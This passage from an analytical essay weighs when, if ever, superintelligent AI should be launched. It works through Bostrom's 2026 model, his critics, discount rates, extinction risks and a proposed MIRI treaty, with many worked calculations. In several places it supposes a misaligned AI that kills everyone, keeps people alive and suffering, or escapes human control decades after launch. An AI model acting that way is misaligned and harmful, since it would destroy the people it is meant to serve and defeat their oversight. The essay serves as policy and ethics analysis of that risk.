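People in poor countries tend to be younger, but they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their youth doesn't mean they can wait longer. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller when measured by the average remaining years of everyone now alive, but it doesn't disappear.

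Much depends on who counts as worse off when the difference between people is one of age:

- If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner.
- If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, the young get priority and the launch should come later.
- If people with shorter lives in total are worse off, the answer varies by country. In rich countries, people around 80 do worst, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. That again favours speed. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

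Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of medicine, which would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

All three measures rank people by how they would fare if AI were never launched. A prioritarian could instead look at how people fare in each possible outcome. If the launch fails, every child alive dies young, and a child who dies at five is among the worst off. The prioritarian would then give extra weight to the victims of a failed launch as well as to the elderly people whom a delay would kill. This would weaken the prioritarian case for speed, and might even reverse it.

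### The full cup

Another objection is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. This view would remove most of the value of a 1,400-year life. It would also give the young priority, because the old have already had their share of life and a failed launch would kill the young before they had theirs.

The full-cup view lowers the cutoff sharply. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before age 70, allowing for the chance of an early death, and success would raise that to 39.4. If years after 70 count for nothing and the quality of life stays the same, the cutoff is 1 − 36/39.4, or about 9% (own calculation), so this person would refuse the 20% gamble.

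Bostrom replies that the view confuses old age with the conditions that usually come with it. Extra years at 85 often bring illness, pain and loneliness, which AI medicine is supposed to remove. Even now, he points out, very old people value their lives more than others assume. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

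The study is good evidence against the view that extra years of life stop having value at 70. It doesn't show that a 900th year would be worth as much as a 30th, which the undiscounted model requires, because the patients were choosing about a single year. A middle possibility is that extra years gradually lose value, which he models separately as risk aversion.

### Children born during a pause

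Roughly a billion children would be born during an eight-year pause, and versions of the person-affecting view differ on whether those children matter to the decision. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* defines such views by their neutrality about creating people, meaning that, other things equal, people may create someone who would have a good life but don't have to. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

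Neutrality has some appeal because someone who is never created isn't there to miss anything. Its drawback is that the lives it ignores could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make existing lives good. It also doesn't settle what a planner owes to a child who doesn't exist yet but soon will.

One version, presentism, counts only the people alive when the planner decides. If a girl will be born two years into a pause, a presentist planner today ignores both the centuries that a successful launch would give her and the life that a failed launch would take from her. Once she is born, the planner counts her as much as anyone else.

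A presentist planner who recalculates every year will therefore keep changing the plan. Today's population ages during the pause, but newborn children keep the average death rate down. If that rate stays at 0.76%, a planner who intended to launch after eight years will launch after about 11 (own calculation). In a more extreme case that Bostrom describes, the people in charge always have decades left to live, so each new group may find its own reasons to delay the launch, and it may never happen.

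Another version, necessitarianism, counts everyone who will exist whatever the planner does, including people not yet born. Whether the girl counts therefore depends on the planner's options. If the choice is between launching now and launching in ten years, she doesn't count, because a failed launch now would prevent her birth. She does count if the options are five years and ten, because she will be born before either date. She would be three at the earlier date, with most of her life ahead of her, so the longer wait is in her interest.

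This matters in practice because nobody can launch a superintelligence today. If the technology is five years away, a necessitarian planner should include children born in those five years, and will be more patient than a presentist who leaves them out. That may count too many children, since a decision about AI could change who meets whom and therefore which children are conceived.

### Many lives for a few long ones

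In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A critic used this to restate the 97% cutoff as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live another 1,400 years. People would then have an average of 42 years left, slightly more than the present 40, so the calculation favours the launch. Most people would call this mass murder, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild.

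Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. His simplest model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and his later models add other considerations, such as the falling value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may be morally different from letting technology proceed, even if the expected numbers are the same. And some people object to a lottery in which some die and others live for centuries, because the resulting lives are very unequal even if everyone had the same chance.

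That answers the charge that he recommends taking a 97% risk, but the difficulty remains, and it also affects the running case. A trade that was certain to kill 1.64 billion people and gave everyone else very long lives would fall well within the cutoff, yet most people would surely refuse it.

Adding up years of life has the same effect on the benefits. Suppose that after a successful launch only one person in a hundred received the treatment and lived 1,400 years, while everyone else lived the usual 40. The average would be 53.6 years and the cutoff would still be 25% (own calculation). Nearly everyone would face a 20% risk of death for someone else's benefit, whereas the surgery analogy assumes that the patient who takes the risk also receives the cure.

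### Futures worse than death

Bostrom's formula scores every catastrophe at zero, so it leaves out launches that would make people wish they were dead. A misaligned AI might keep people alive and suffering. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly might let a few powerful people hold everyone else in permanent servitude.

Such outcomes could change the timing even if they were uncommon. Suppose that 19 out of 20 catastrophes kill everyone, and the twentieth leads to a future 20 times as bad as success is good. The average catastrophe is then as far below death as success is above it, so each percentage point of risk counts double. With his original death rate, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 9.3% and the wait grows from eight months to about seven years. Launching now would still be better than never launching, worth the equivalent of 840 good years compared with 40 (own calculations).

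However, some people might survive misaligned AI. Bostrom argues that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be even higher than the tolerable probability of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors have lives worth living.

People disagree about how likely the terrible outcomes are. Some argue that servitude is unlikely because nobody would profit from it once machines did every job better than people. The reply is that some people enjoy dominating others, even when it isn't profitable. If such people are the main danger, a pause may not help much, because technical safety research makes an AI more obedient but doesn't make its owners kinder.

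### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of ignoring what living people want. He thinks that if you offered the average person a 1,000-year life and asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for it, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would more likely find the question absurd. That is a guess, and people may well give poor answers to a question so far from their experience. But overriding their answers to give them more years would be paternalism, as he says, and it could kill them all.

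Living people also care about what happens after they die. If a person-affecting view counted people's wishes as well as their years of life, extinction would be bad partly because so many people want humanity to continue. Bostrom doubts that this concern has much influence on public decisions. He observes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, and often leave debts to later generations.

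Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait, though, because the curve is so flat. With his original death rate, people willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, cutting the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4% (own calculation).

Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he does not ask for unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Another critic raised a related objection, that a social planner seems to choose the operation in the surgery analogy rather than the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks, and that the trade-offs are the same whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the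 calculation, but it also means that a launch could lengthen the average person's expected life and still wrong the people who refused the risk.

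## The argument from future generations and the survival of humanity

Bostrom's 2026 model leaves out everyone who might live later, though more than twenty years earlier he made one of the best-known arguments for counting them.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how many people an advanced civilisation could support if it settled the reachable part of the universe. The number is so large that every year of delay prevents an enormous number of good lives, because stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should focus on safety rather than on advancing technology as fast as possible. Safety here means the probability that humanity eventually settles the universe at all.

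Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the value they could support, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of its value.

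Bostrom recommended only "a modified version" of this conclusion for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. They also have reason to fear extinction, since it would kill them. But they must live to see a long future to enjoy it, so speed matters far more to them, provided that medicine has a realistic chance of extending their lives in time. On the impersonal view, a delay of ten million years would be well worth accepting for a lower risk of extinction, but everyone now alive would die long before it ended.

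Bostrom drew the same contrast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* when he discussed whether faster progress in computer hardware is good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought it was probably bad on the impersonal view, because superintelligence would arrive sooner, developers could build it by brute force with less understanding, and small projects that cared less about safety would have a better chance of building it first. The person-affecting view favours speed, because people now alive may die this century and advanced technology might save them.

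The summary agrees but adds that this preference for speed should weaken once other technologies offer even a modest chance of very long life, as it does in Bostrom's 2026 model.

The impersonal argument supports delay, but not necessarily a permanent halt. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach the long future, never launching it loses almost as much as extinction does. Suppose the chance of reaching that future without superintelligence is 30%. Launching at a 20% probability of catastrophe raises the chance to 80%, and launching improves the odds as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 70% (own calculation). A planner who counts every future generation could therefore accept a larger risk than most of Jones's planners do, once waiting could no longer reduce it.

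### What a one-year pause must achieve

Even a future population much smaller than Bostrom's estimate is enough to change the decision. About 62 million people would die during a one-year pause. Launching immediately would save them only if it succeeded, so at a 20% catastrophe probability the pause causes an expected 50 million additional deaths, or 0.6% of everyone alive. If extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the pause's expected benefit equals its expected harm when it cuts the catastrophe probability by 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%. If extinction is worse than that, a smaller cut is enough.

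| Badness of extinction (deaths of everyone alive = 1) | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points | Rate of safety progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3% a year |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.3% a year |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.03% a year |

*Own calculations for a one-year pause at a 20% catastrophe probability.*

If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, a one-year pause cuts it by two percentage points, which is enough to justify the pause in every row. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the pause cuts it by 0.2 of a point. That is too little for a planner who counts only the deaths of living people, but more than three times what is needed if extinction is ten times as bad as those deaths alone. When safety progress is slow, whether a pause is justified therefore depends on how much worse the planner thinks extinction would be than the deaths alone.

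These figures assume that a successful launch would have saved everyone who dies during the pause. If new treatments would have reached only half of them in time, the required cuts are half as large. The figures also count each death equally, which makes sense if AI could restore an 85-year-old to youth. If it could only give her two more years, she would lose much less from the pause than a child would from a catastrophe.

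Extinction could be ten or a hundred times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive even if civilisation would never have spread across galaxies. If a life that never happens counts as much as a death, the multiple is ten when extinction prevents about 74 billion later lives. That is about 590 years of births, at roughly a billion every eight years. A multiple of a hundred takes about 6,500 years of births (own calculations).

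### Other ways for humanity to die out

The figures in the table leave out the risk that humanity could die out during a pause from something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. This risk of delay matters a great deal on the impersonal view. *Superintelligence 27* distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in its present condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Bostrom prefers slower hardware progress largely because he judges the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk of launching AI.

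If other causes carry a 10% chance of extinction per century and a successful launch would end that danger, a one-year pause must cut the AI risk by at least 0.08 percentage points to make up for the extra year of exposure (own calculation). This threshold stays the same however much future generations count, because counting more future people makes extinction by war or pandemic worse by as much as extinction by AI. It does make ordinary deaths relatively less important.

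The impersonal planner's best launch date follows from a rule much like Bostrom's rule for existing people. If s is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and the future is long enough that lost years hardly matter, the planner should launch when the catastrophe probability falls to

s/(s + r).

The planner waits about 29 years if other risks are 10% a century and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, whereas Bostrom's original formula for existing people gave eight months. The planner's wait grows to 51 years if other risks are 1% a century. If other risks are again 10% a century but the AI risk falls by 1% a year, the planner waits 74 years, while existing people would launch at once (own calculations).

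In the same reading-group summary, Kenzi Amodei objects that the other risks could be larger than Bostrom supposes. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have found no sign of another civilisation, so some step between a star's formation and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, the obstacle is probably not a rogue AI that spreads through space, because such an AI would be as visible as its creators. The danger would more likely come from something else, which would make waiting riskier than it looks.

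The argument is weak evidence about the next few decades. A reader of the summary replied that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading through space. Another thought the known risks were far too small to stop nearly every civilisation, which makes it more likely that we have already passed the hard step, perhaps the origin of life. Still, an impersonal case for a long pause needs an estimate of these other dangers as well as of the danger from AI.

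### How much weight should the unborn have?

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That implies at least 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the number of people now alive. If extinction is that bad, and ignoring other extinction risks, a one-year pause would break even if it cut extinction risk by about half a millionth of a percentage point (own calculations). Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause that precisely, so the choice between pausing and proceeding would depend on a number too small to check.

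Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that 2013 claim literally as a guide to policy. He now says the same of Bostrom's 2026 paper, even more strongly. He also finds the paper's limited scope suspiciously convenient, because it lets Bostrom recommend speed and, when challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they answer first, especially if AI could kill everyone before they reach the rest.

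In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said that philosophers often work out what follows from positions they don't fully accept, and that his earlier papers had done so for the impersonal view. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but someone who reads only the 2026 paper gets a recommendation to launch within months or a few years, even though his other premises support waiting far longer.

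Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, rejects the impersonal argument. If each of more than 10^23 potential people has significant moral weight, he argues, the billions now alive count for almost nothing by comparison. He calls this a "ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. He also distinguishes between failing to help someone and blocking help by force. In his view, a government that stops companies from developing a cure harms the patients who die without it, much as a gunman who kept a surgeon from operating would harm the patient.

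Barnett's objection works well against Bostrom's largest numbers, but less well against a planner who counts the next few centuries. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, living people still account for a tenth of the loss. Barnett also acknowledges that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low. At a 20% risk, launching would kill an expected 1.64 billion of the living people he wants to protect.

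One of Bostrom's critics asks what would have happened if every earlier generation had applied his model and staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. If ten generations in a row each took a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving all ten (own calculation). Bostrom could answer that no earlier generation had a technology with a serious chance of ending ageing, and that one success would remove most of the reason to gamble again. The example is still a good reason not to treat his model as a general principle, because each generation would be gambling with the lives of people who had no say.

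### Do living people care whether humanity continues?

Critics of the 2026 model also argue that it misstates the interests of the people it does count. Most people want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end, and counting only their own years of life leaves those wishes out.

Bostrom's argument that people's concern for each other roughly cancels out doesn't answer this objection. Haggstrom points out that the argument covers only people alive today. He also cares about future generations, and the model includes no unborn people who want a faster launch for his sake, so nothing offsets his concern for them. Bostrom agreed in his replies that people have such preferences, but said that a preference for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had postponed.

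Another critic proposed asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident nearly all would call it a catastrophe. He added that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste with centuries in mind. He argued that when governments neglect the distant future, it is usually because they can't predict it, but anyone can predict that a country will have no future if all its people die.

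Barnett replied that almost every test of the claim he could think of seemed to count against it. People around the world are having fewer children. Research on saving and time discounting doesn't suggest much concern for the distant future either. Political debates are mostly about people now alive. Climate policy is the notable exception, but it keeps losing to the demand for cheap fossil fuels. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way.

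Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A couple may have one child because housing is expensive and still want humanity to continue. Saving decisions mostly show how people weigh the present against their own old age. Emissions keep rising partly because no country can stop climate change alone, so each has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others. The survey result is more direct, but it concerns the plainest version of the question, and people might answer differently after thinking about everything that extinction would end.

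Barnett argues that people's concern for humanity's future is too weak to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. The break-even figures partly support him. If people saw humanity's end as an additional loss half as bad as losing their own remaining lives, the cut in risk needed to justify a one-year pause would fall only from 0.6 to 0.4 of a percentage point. For it to fall to 0.06, they would have to value humanity's survival nine times as much as their own remaining lives (own calculations), which few people seem to do.

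A moderate concern can still lengthen the pause considerably, because waiting a few more years reduces people's expected lives so little. So the model probably does leave out something people want, as the critics argue, but Barnett is probably right that its value is much smaller than the loss the impersonal view assigns to extinction.

### Caution on behalf of the living

Some arguments for caution don't depend on future generations. In his work on spending to reduce AI risk, Jones again values a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger were spread over two decades, the United States could justify spending 5% of its income every year to remove it. For comparison, he estimates that the country in effect gave up 4% of its income during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about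 0.3%.

This method isn't reliable for a risk as large as the 20% in the running case. It implies that avoiding the risk would be worth $2 million per person, or about twenty years' output (own calculation), and people can't pay more than they have. But it still clearly suggests that avoiding the risk is worth a great deal, even without counting people not yet born.

How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones's rule for the best share of income, x, is

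x/(1 − x) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With deliberately low numbers (an effectiveness of 0.1, a risk of 0.1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption), the country should still spend about 1.8% of its income. With his central values, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If either the risk or the effectiveness were five times lower, that dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth, and the best level of spending would be zero.

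In Jones's simulations, what he calls "modest altruism" towards later generations raised the average best share to spend from 8.1% to 18.4%. Keeping people purely selfish but allowing an initial risk of up to 10%, instead of 2%, raised it slightly more, to 20.7%.

These results support spending on safety, but not necessarily a pause. A country can fund safety research while AI development continues, whereas a pause postpones any medical benefits. If money alone could make AI safe quickly, a selfish population would have good reason to spend heavily but little reason to pause.

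In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the benefits to present citizens, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't think democratic governments can base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

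### Is a 10% risk enough for a halt?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants a halt rather than just more spending. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development before it becomes dangerous. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones, track AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It would last until the dangers had been dealt with, potentially for decades.

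They think AI companies are not on track to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. But they say a much lower risk, a 10% chance of extinction, is "unacceptable" and should be enough to motivate governments to act. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

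They mainly compare AI with other dangerous technologies. Governments impose strict controls on nuclear power, for example, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They argue that it would be inconsistent to accept a 10% chance that everyone dies.

The comparison strongly supports regulating AI at least as strictly as nuclear power. It supports a halt of several decades less strongly, because a country that tightens nuclear safety still gets its electricity, while a halt delays the main benefits of superintelligence until it ends. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

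Whether a 10% risk of extinction is enough to justify a halt depends on how long the halt lasts and on what AI could do for medicine. Suppose AI would save everyone who now dies, and the halt would remove the whole risk. If extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the halt does more good than harm only if it lasts less than about 13 years. If extinction is ten times as bad, the limit rises to about 130 years (own calculations, with deaths at the present rate). A treaty lasting decades would exceed the first limit but fall well within the second. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still support such a treaty if they thought AI would save far fewer lives.

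### When doom is nearly certain

These choices about values hardly matter on the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who, as Scher and colleagues note, expect superintelligence built with anything like current techniques to kill everyone. If the probability of catastrophe is 99%, launching now gives people an average of 14 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches (own calculation). An immediate launch is then the wrong choice under both Bostrom's model for existing people and an impersonal model. People who share values can therefore disagree about pausing if some think doom almost certain and others think it fairly unlikely.

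The choice of values matters again if safety research starts to succeed. Suppose the risk from launching AI begins at 99% and falls each year by 1% of its current value. On Bostrom's original assumptions, the best time to launch for existing people is after about 35 years, when the risk is still 69%. An impersonal planner who faces a 10% chance of extinction per century from other causes should wait about 230 years, until the risk is below 10% (own calculations).

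## How caring less about the future can favour either choice

The waits of 35 and 230 years rest on the assumption that a year of life counts the same whenever someone lives it. A planner with a positive rate of pure time preference, ρ, gives later years less weight. In some of the models, this makes the planner more cautious about gambling with humanity's future, though one might expect the opposite, and a change in ρ alone can reverse the choice.

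### One formula for longer lives

Suppose AI makes people live longer and changes nothing else. If the chance of dying is m every year, a person has a probability of e^(−mt) of being alive in t years. Pure time preference multiplies the weight of that year by a further e^(−ρt). Added up over all future years, a life is worth 1/(ρ + m) years, so discounting has the same effect as an extra risk of death. Never launching is then worth 1/(ρ + m0), a successful launch is worth 1/(ρ + m1), and the risk cutoff is

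1 − (ρ + m1)/(ρ + m0).

Both main models contain this formula. In Bostrom's model, m0 is 2.5% and m1 is about 0.07%, which gives 97% without discounting. Jones subtracts the birth rate, b, from ρ because his planner counts everyone alive at each date, and births increase that number over time. In his baseline, ρ − b is 1%, and the formula gives 25% from halved mortality alone. Higher consumption raises this to 29% at γ = 2.

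The same cutoff can be written as (m0 − m1)/(ρ + m0). Since ρ appears only in the denominator, a planner who discounts more steeply accepts less risk. A failed launch takes away the next few decades, which are discounted relatively little, while a success mostly adds later years, which are discounted more. At a ρ of 3%, Bostrom's medium rate, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years that people have now are worth 18, so the cutoff falls to 44%.

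The running case still passes, and would do so at any ρ up to 9.6% (own calculation). With a smaller medical gain, the discount rate can decide the choice. Suppose again that success adds only 20 years to the remaining 40. Without discounting, the cutoff is 33%, so the planner accepts a 20% risk. At a 3% discount rate, a successful launch is worth 21.4 years and never launching is worth 18.2. A 20% risk reduces the expected value of launching to 17.1 years, so the planner should now refuse, and the cutoff falls to 15%. The choice switches at a ρ of about 1.7%.

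| ρ | Cutoff if success gives 1,400 years | Cutoff if success gives 60 years | Verdict at 20% if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | Proceed |
| 0.5% | 81% | 28% | Proceed |
| 1.5% | 61% | 21% | Proceed |
| 3% | 44% | 15% | Do not proceed |
| 5% | 32% | 11% | Do not proceed |

*Own calculations from the common formula, with 40 years of remaining life without AI.*

### A head start or a lasting gain

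Jones also tried much weaker discounting, with ρ − b at −0.45%. The figure is negative because the birth rate, b, exceeds ρ, but mortality, m, keeps the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, above zero. Assuming a singularity with infinite consumption, he found that the cutoffs moved in opposite directions.

| | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Mortality halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

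*Risk cutoffs from Jones, at γ = 2.*

With γ = 2, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility, so a singularity only gives them a head start. In the baseline, the head start is worth 25 and the future at risk is worth 350. With less discounting, the head start is worth 39 and the future at risk is worth 1,273 (own calculations). The planner accepts less risk because the value of the head start has grown by about half, while the value of the future at risk has more than tripled. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the value of the head start stays finite but the value of the future at risk grows without limit, so the cutoff for acceptable risk falls to zero.

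Even with steep discounting, this planner accepts only limited risk. At γ = 2, the cutoff for a singularity never exceeds 14.3%, however little the planner cares about the future. If AI brings 10% growth instead, the cutoff peaks at 5.7% and then declines as the discount rate rises, because growth takes time to make people richer and a very impatient planner won't wait. If AI brings only income, no discount rate leads a planner with γ = 2 to accept the running case (own calculations).

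In Jones's model, longer lives are a lasting gain because people without AI never catch up. In the low-discounting case, halving mortality with AI lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. A successful launch is then worth about 14,000, compared with about 1,233 for never launching (own calculations). The common formula alone gives a cutoff of 91%, so nearly all of Jones's result comes from mortality.

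That result depends heavily on Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate, which lets lower mortality speed up population growth. If the birth rate b fell by as much as the mortality rate m, the effective discount rate would be the same with and without AI. Longer lives would then add nothing to the cutoff (own calculation), because the same number of people would be alive at each date and Jones's planner is indifferent to whether they are the same people. Less discounting would lower the cutoff, as it does when AI only raises income.

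Jones's example with fixed lifespans doesn't remove this difficulty, because longer lives enlarge the population in that example too. Bostrom's planner avoids it because his model includes only people now alive, who care whether they or someone else will be living in a hundred years.

Extra income can also be a lasting gain if utility has no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. This holds in their results for γ = 1 and 30% growth, where the highest risk people would accept rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. At γ = 1.5, however, it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%, so their claim is wrong for the value of γ they prefer. The results differ because faster growth keeps widening the welfare gap between a world with AI and one without it at γ = 1, whereas at γ = 1.5 the gap eventually closes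 and patience makes the planner more cautious.

### When the catastrophe comes later

So far, the catastrophe has come at launch, before anyone could benefit. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes people rich for a time and then certainly kills them all. With γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept this AI if extinction came at least 196 years after it took over. The minimum falls to 118 years at a discount rate of 5%, and rises to 613 years at 1% and 3,567 years at 0.2%. With no discounting, the planner would always refuse, because any finite future is worth less than an endless one. Here caring less about the future favours proceeding, as intuition suggests.

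The 196 years are closely related to the 0.28% cutoff for immediate extinction at the same settings, because at 3% everything that happens more than 196 years from now carries 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. The planner therefore regards certain extinction in 196 years as no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction today. If welfare were constant, a 20% risk today would be as bad as certain extinction in 54 years at a ρ of 3%, or in 322 years at 0.5% (own calculations). Few people would accept the 54-year equivalence on reflection, which is a reason to doubt that 3% expresses how much a society should care about its future.

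The timing of the danger can reverse the planner's earlier choice. With a ρ of 3% and a success that adds 20 years of life, the planner refused a 20% risk of immediate catastrophe. If the catastrophe came six years after launch, and people enjoyed the lower death rate until then, the planner would be roughly indifferent, and with any longer delay would proceed (own calculation). Someone who expects AI to remain safe for decades before humans lose control of it should therefore be careful about using a high discount rate, because it discounts much of the harm.

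In Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 1 and 30% growth, the planner accepts less immediate risk as the discount rate rises from 0.2% to 5%. But if the danger builds up as people consume more, the highest long-run extinction risk the planner would accept rises from 0.4% to 2% a year.

Willingness to pay for safety follows a similar pattern. To prevent certain extinction in 100 years, the same planner would give up 92% of consumption every year at a discount rate of 3%, but only 27% at 5%. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87% at 3% and 81% at 5%. These shares are implausibly large, but comparing them shows that the discount rate matters far more for a distant danger than for an immediate one.

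### Discounting and the launch date

Bostrom adds both discounting and quality of life to his timing rule. Write q0 for the quality of a year before AI and q1 for the quality of a year after a successful launch. The planner should launch once the catastrophe probability falls to

[m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r).

With ρ at zero and no difference in quality, this reduces to the undiscounted rule.

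| ρ | Wait if life after AI is equally good | Wait if life after AI is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 0.5% | 1 year | None |
| 1.5% | 1.7 years | None |
| 3% | 2.6 years | None |
| 5% | 3.8 years | None |

*Own calculations from Bostrom's formula, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.*

Bostrom notes that discounting the future can favour either pausing or proceeding, depending on how much better AI makes life. If AI only lengthens life, most of its benefit comes far in the future, so an impatient planner has little reason to risk the present for it. If AI also improves life, part of the benefit begins at launch, and the same planner would dislike waiting for it.

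The switching point follows from what an extremely impatient planner would do. Such a planner cares only about the immediate future and compares ordinary life now, worth q0, with a chance of 1 − p of a life worth q1. Launching is better if p is below 1 − q0/q1. As ρ rises from zero, the threshold for launch moves steadily from its undiscounted value towards this one. Discounting therefore shortens the wait if 1 − q0/q1 is the higher of the two, and lengthens it if it is the lower. They are equal when

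(m0 − (q0/q1) × m1)/(m0 + r) = 1 − q0/q1,

and solving for the quality ratio gives

q1/q0 = 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

In the running case, the ratio is 1 + 0.0243/0.105, or about 1.23. A higher ρ therefore means a longer wait if life after a successful launch is less than 23% better than life today, and a shorter wait if it is more than 23% better. At that ratio, the planner launches when the risk reaches 18.7%, after about seven and a half months, whatever the discount rate (own calculations). An AI that cured most illness and made people much richer could plausibly improve life by more than a quarter, so if Bostrom's hopes for the technology are right, a higher ρ probably favours an earlier launch.

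The switching point is higher when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, life would have to become 3.4 times as good before discounting favoured speed, whereas if it falls by 50% a year, a 4% improvement would be enough (own calculations).

Even a wonderful life after AI wouldn't justify launching however high the risk. As q1 grows without limit, the risk threshold for launching approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is 34% when ρ is 3%. A planner who began with a 50% risk would still wait about 3.6 years (own calculations). Once life after AI is good enough, the planner mainly wants to maximise the chance of reaching it, so doubling its value again hardly changes the decision.

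The immediate launches in the table depend largely on Bostrom's high death rate of 2.5%. With the death rate used earlier, which starts at 0.76% and rises as people age, a planner who expects life to become twice as good waits about eight years without discounting and about two years at a ρ of 3%. If life becomes no better, the same discounting lengthens the wait from a little over eight years to ten (own calculations). Using this death rate therefore removes the immediate launch at 3% but makes the effect of discounting larger. Whether discounting shortens or lengthens the wait still depends on how much better life becomes.

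Discounting can also cut short a wait that would otherwise last decades. If a separate medical breakthrough lowered the death rate to its post-launch level, a planner who expected life to become twice as good would wait about 39 years without discounting, until the risk had fallen to 0.3%. With a ρ of 3%, the same planner would launch after 5.4 years, at a risk of 11% (own calculations). Bostrom likewise argues that people in a world where nobody dies could still want to launch, because they would be tired of waiting for a better life.

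All of this assumes a constant discount rate, but people often discount short delays much more steeply than long ones. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be something like 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. A planner with this kind of impatience might schedule a launch for next year, find the immediate danger too frightening when the day came, and keep postponing it, so that a short pause became permanent without anyone having planned it. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

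### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

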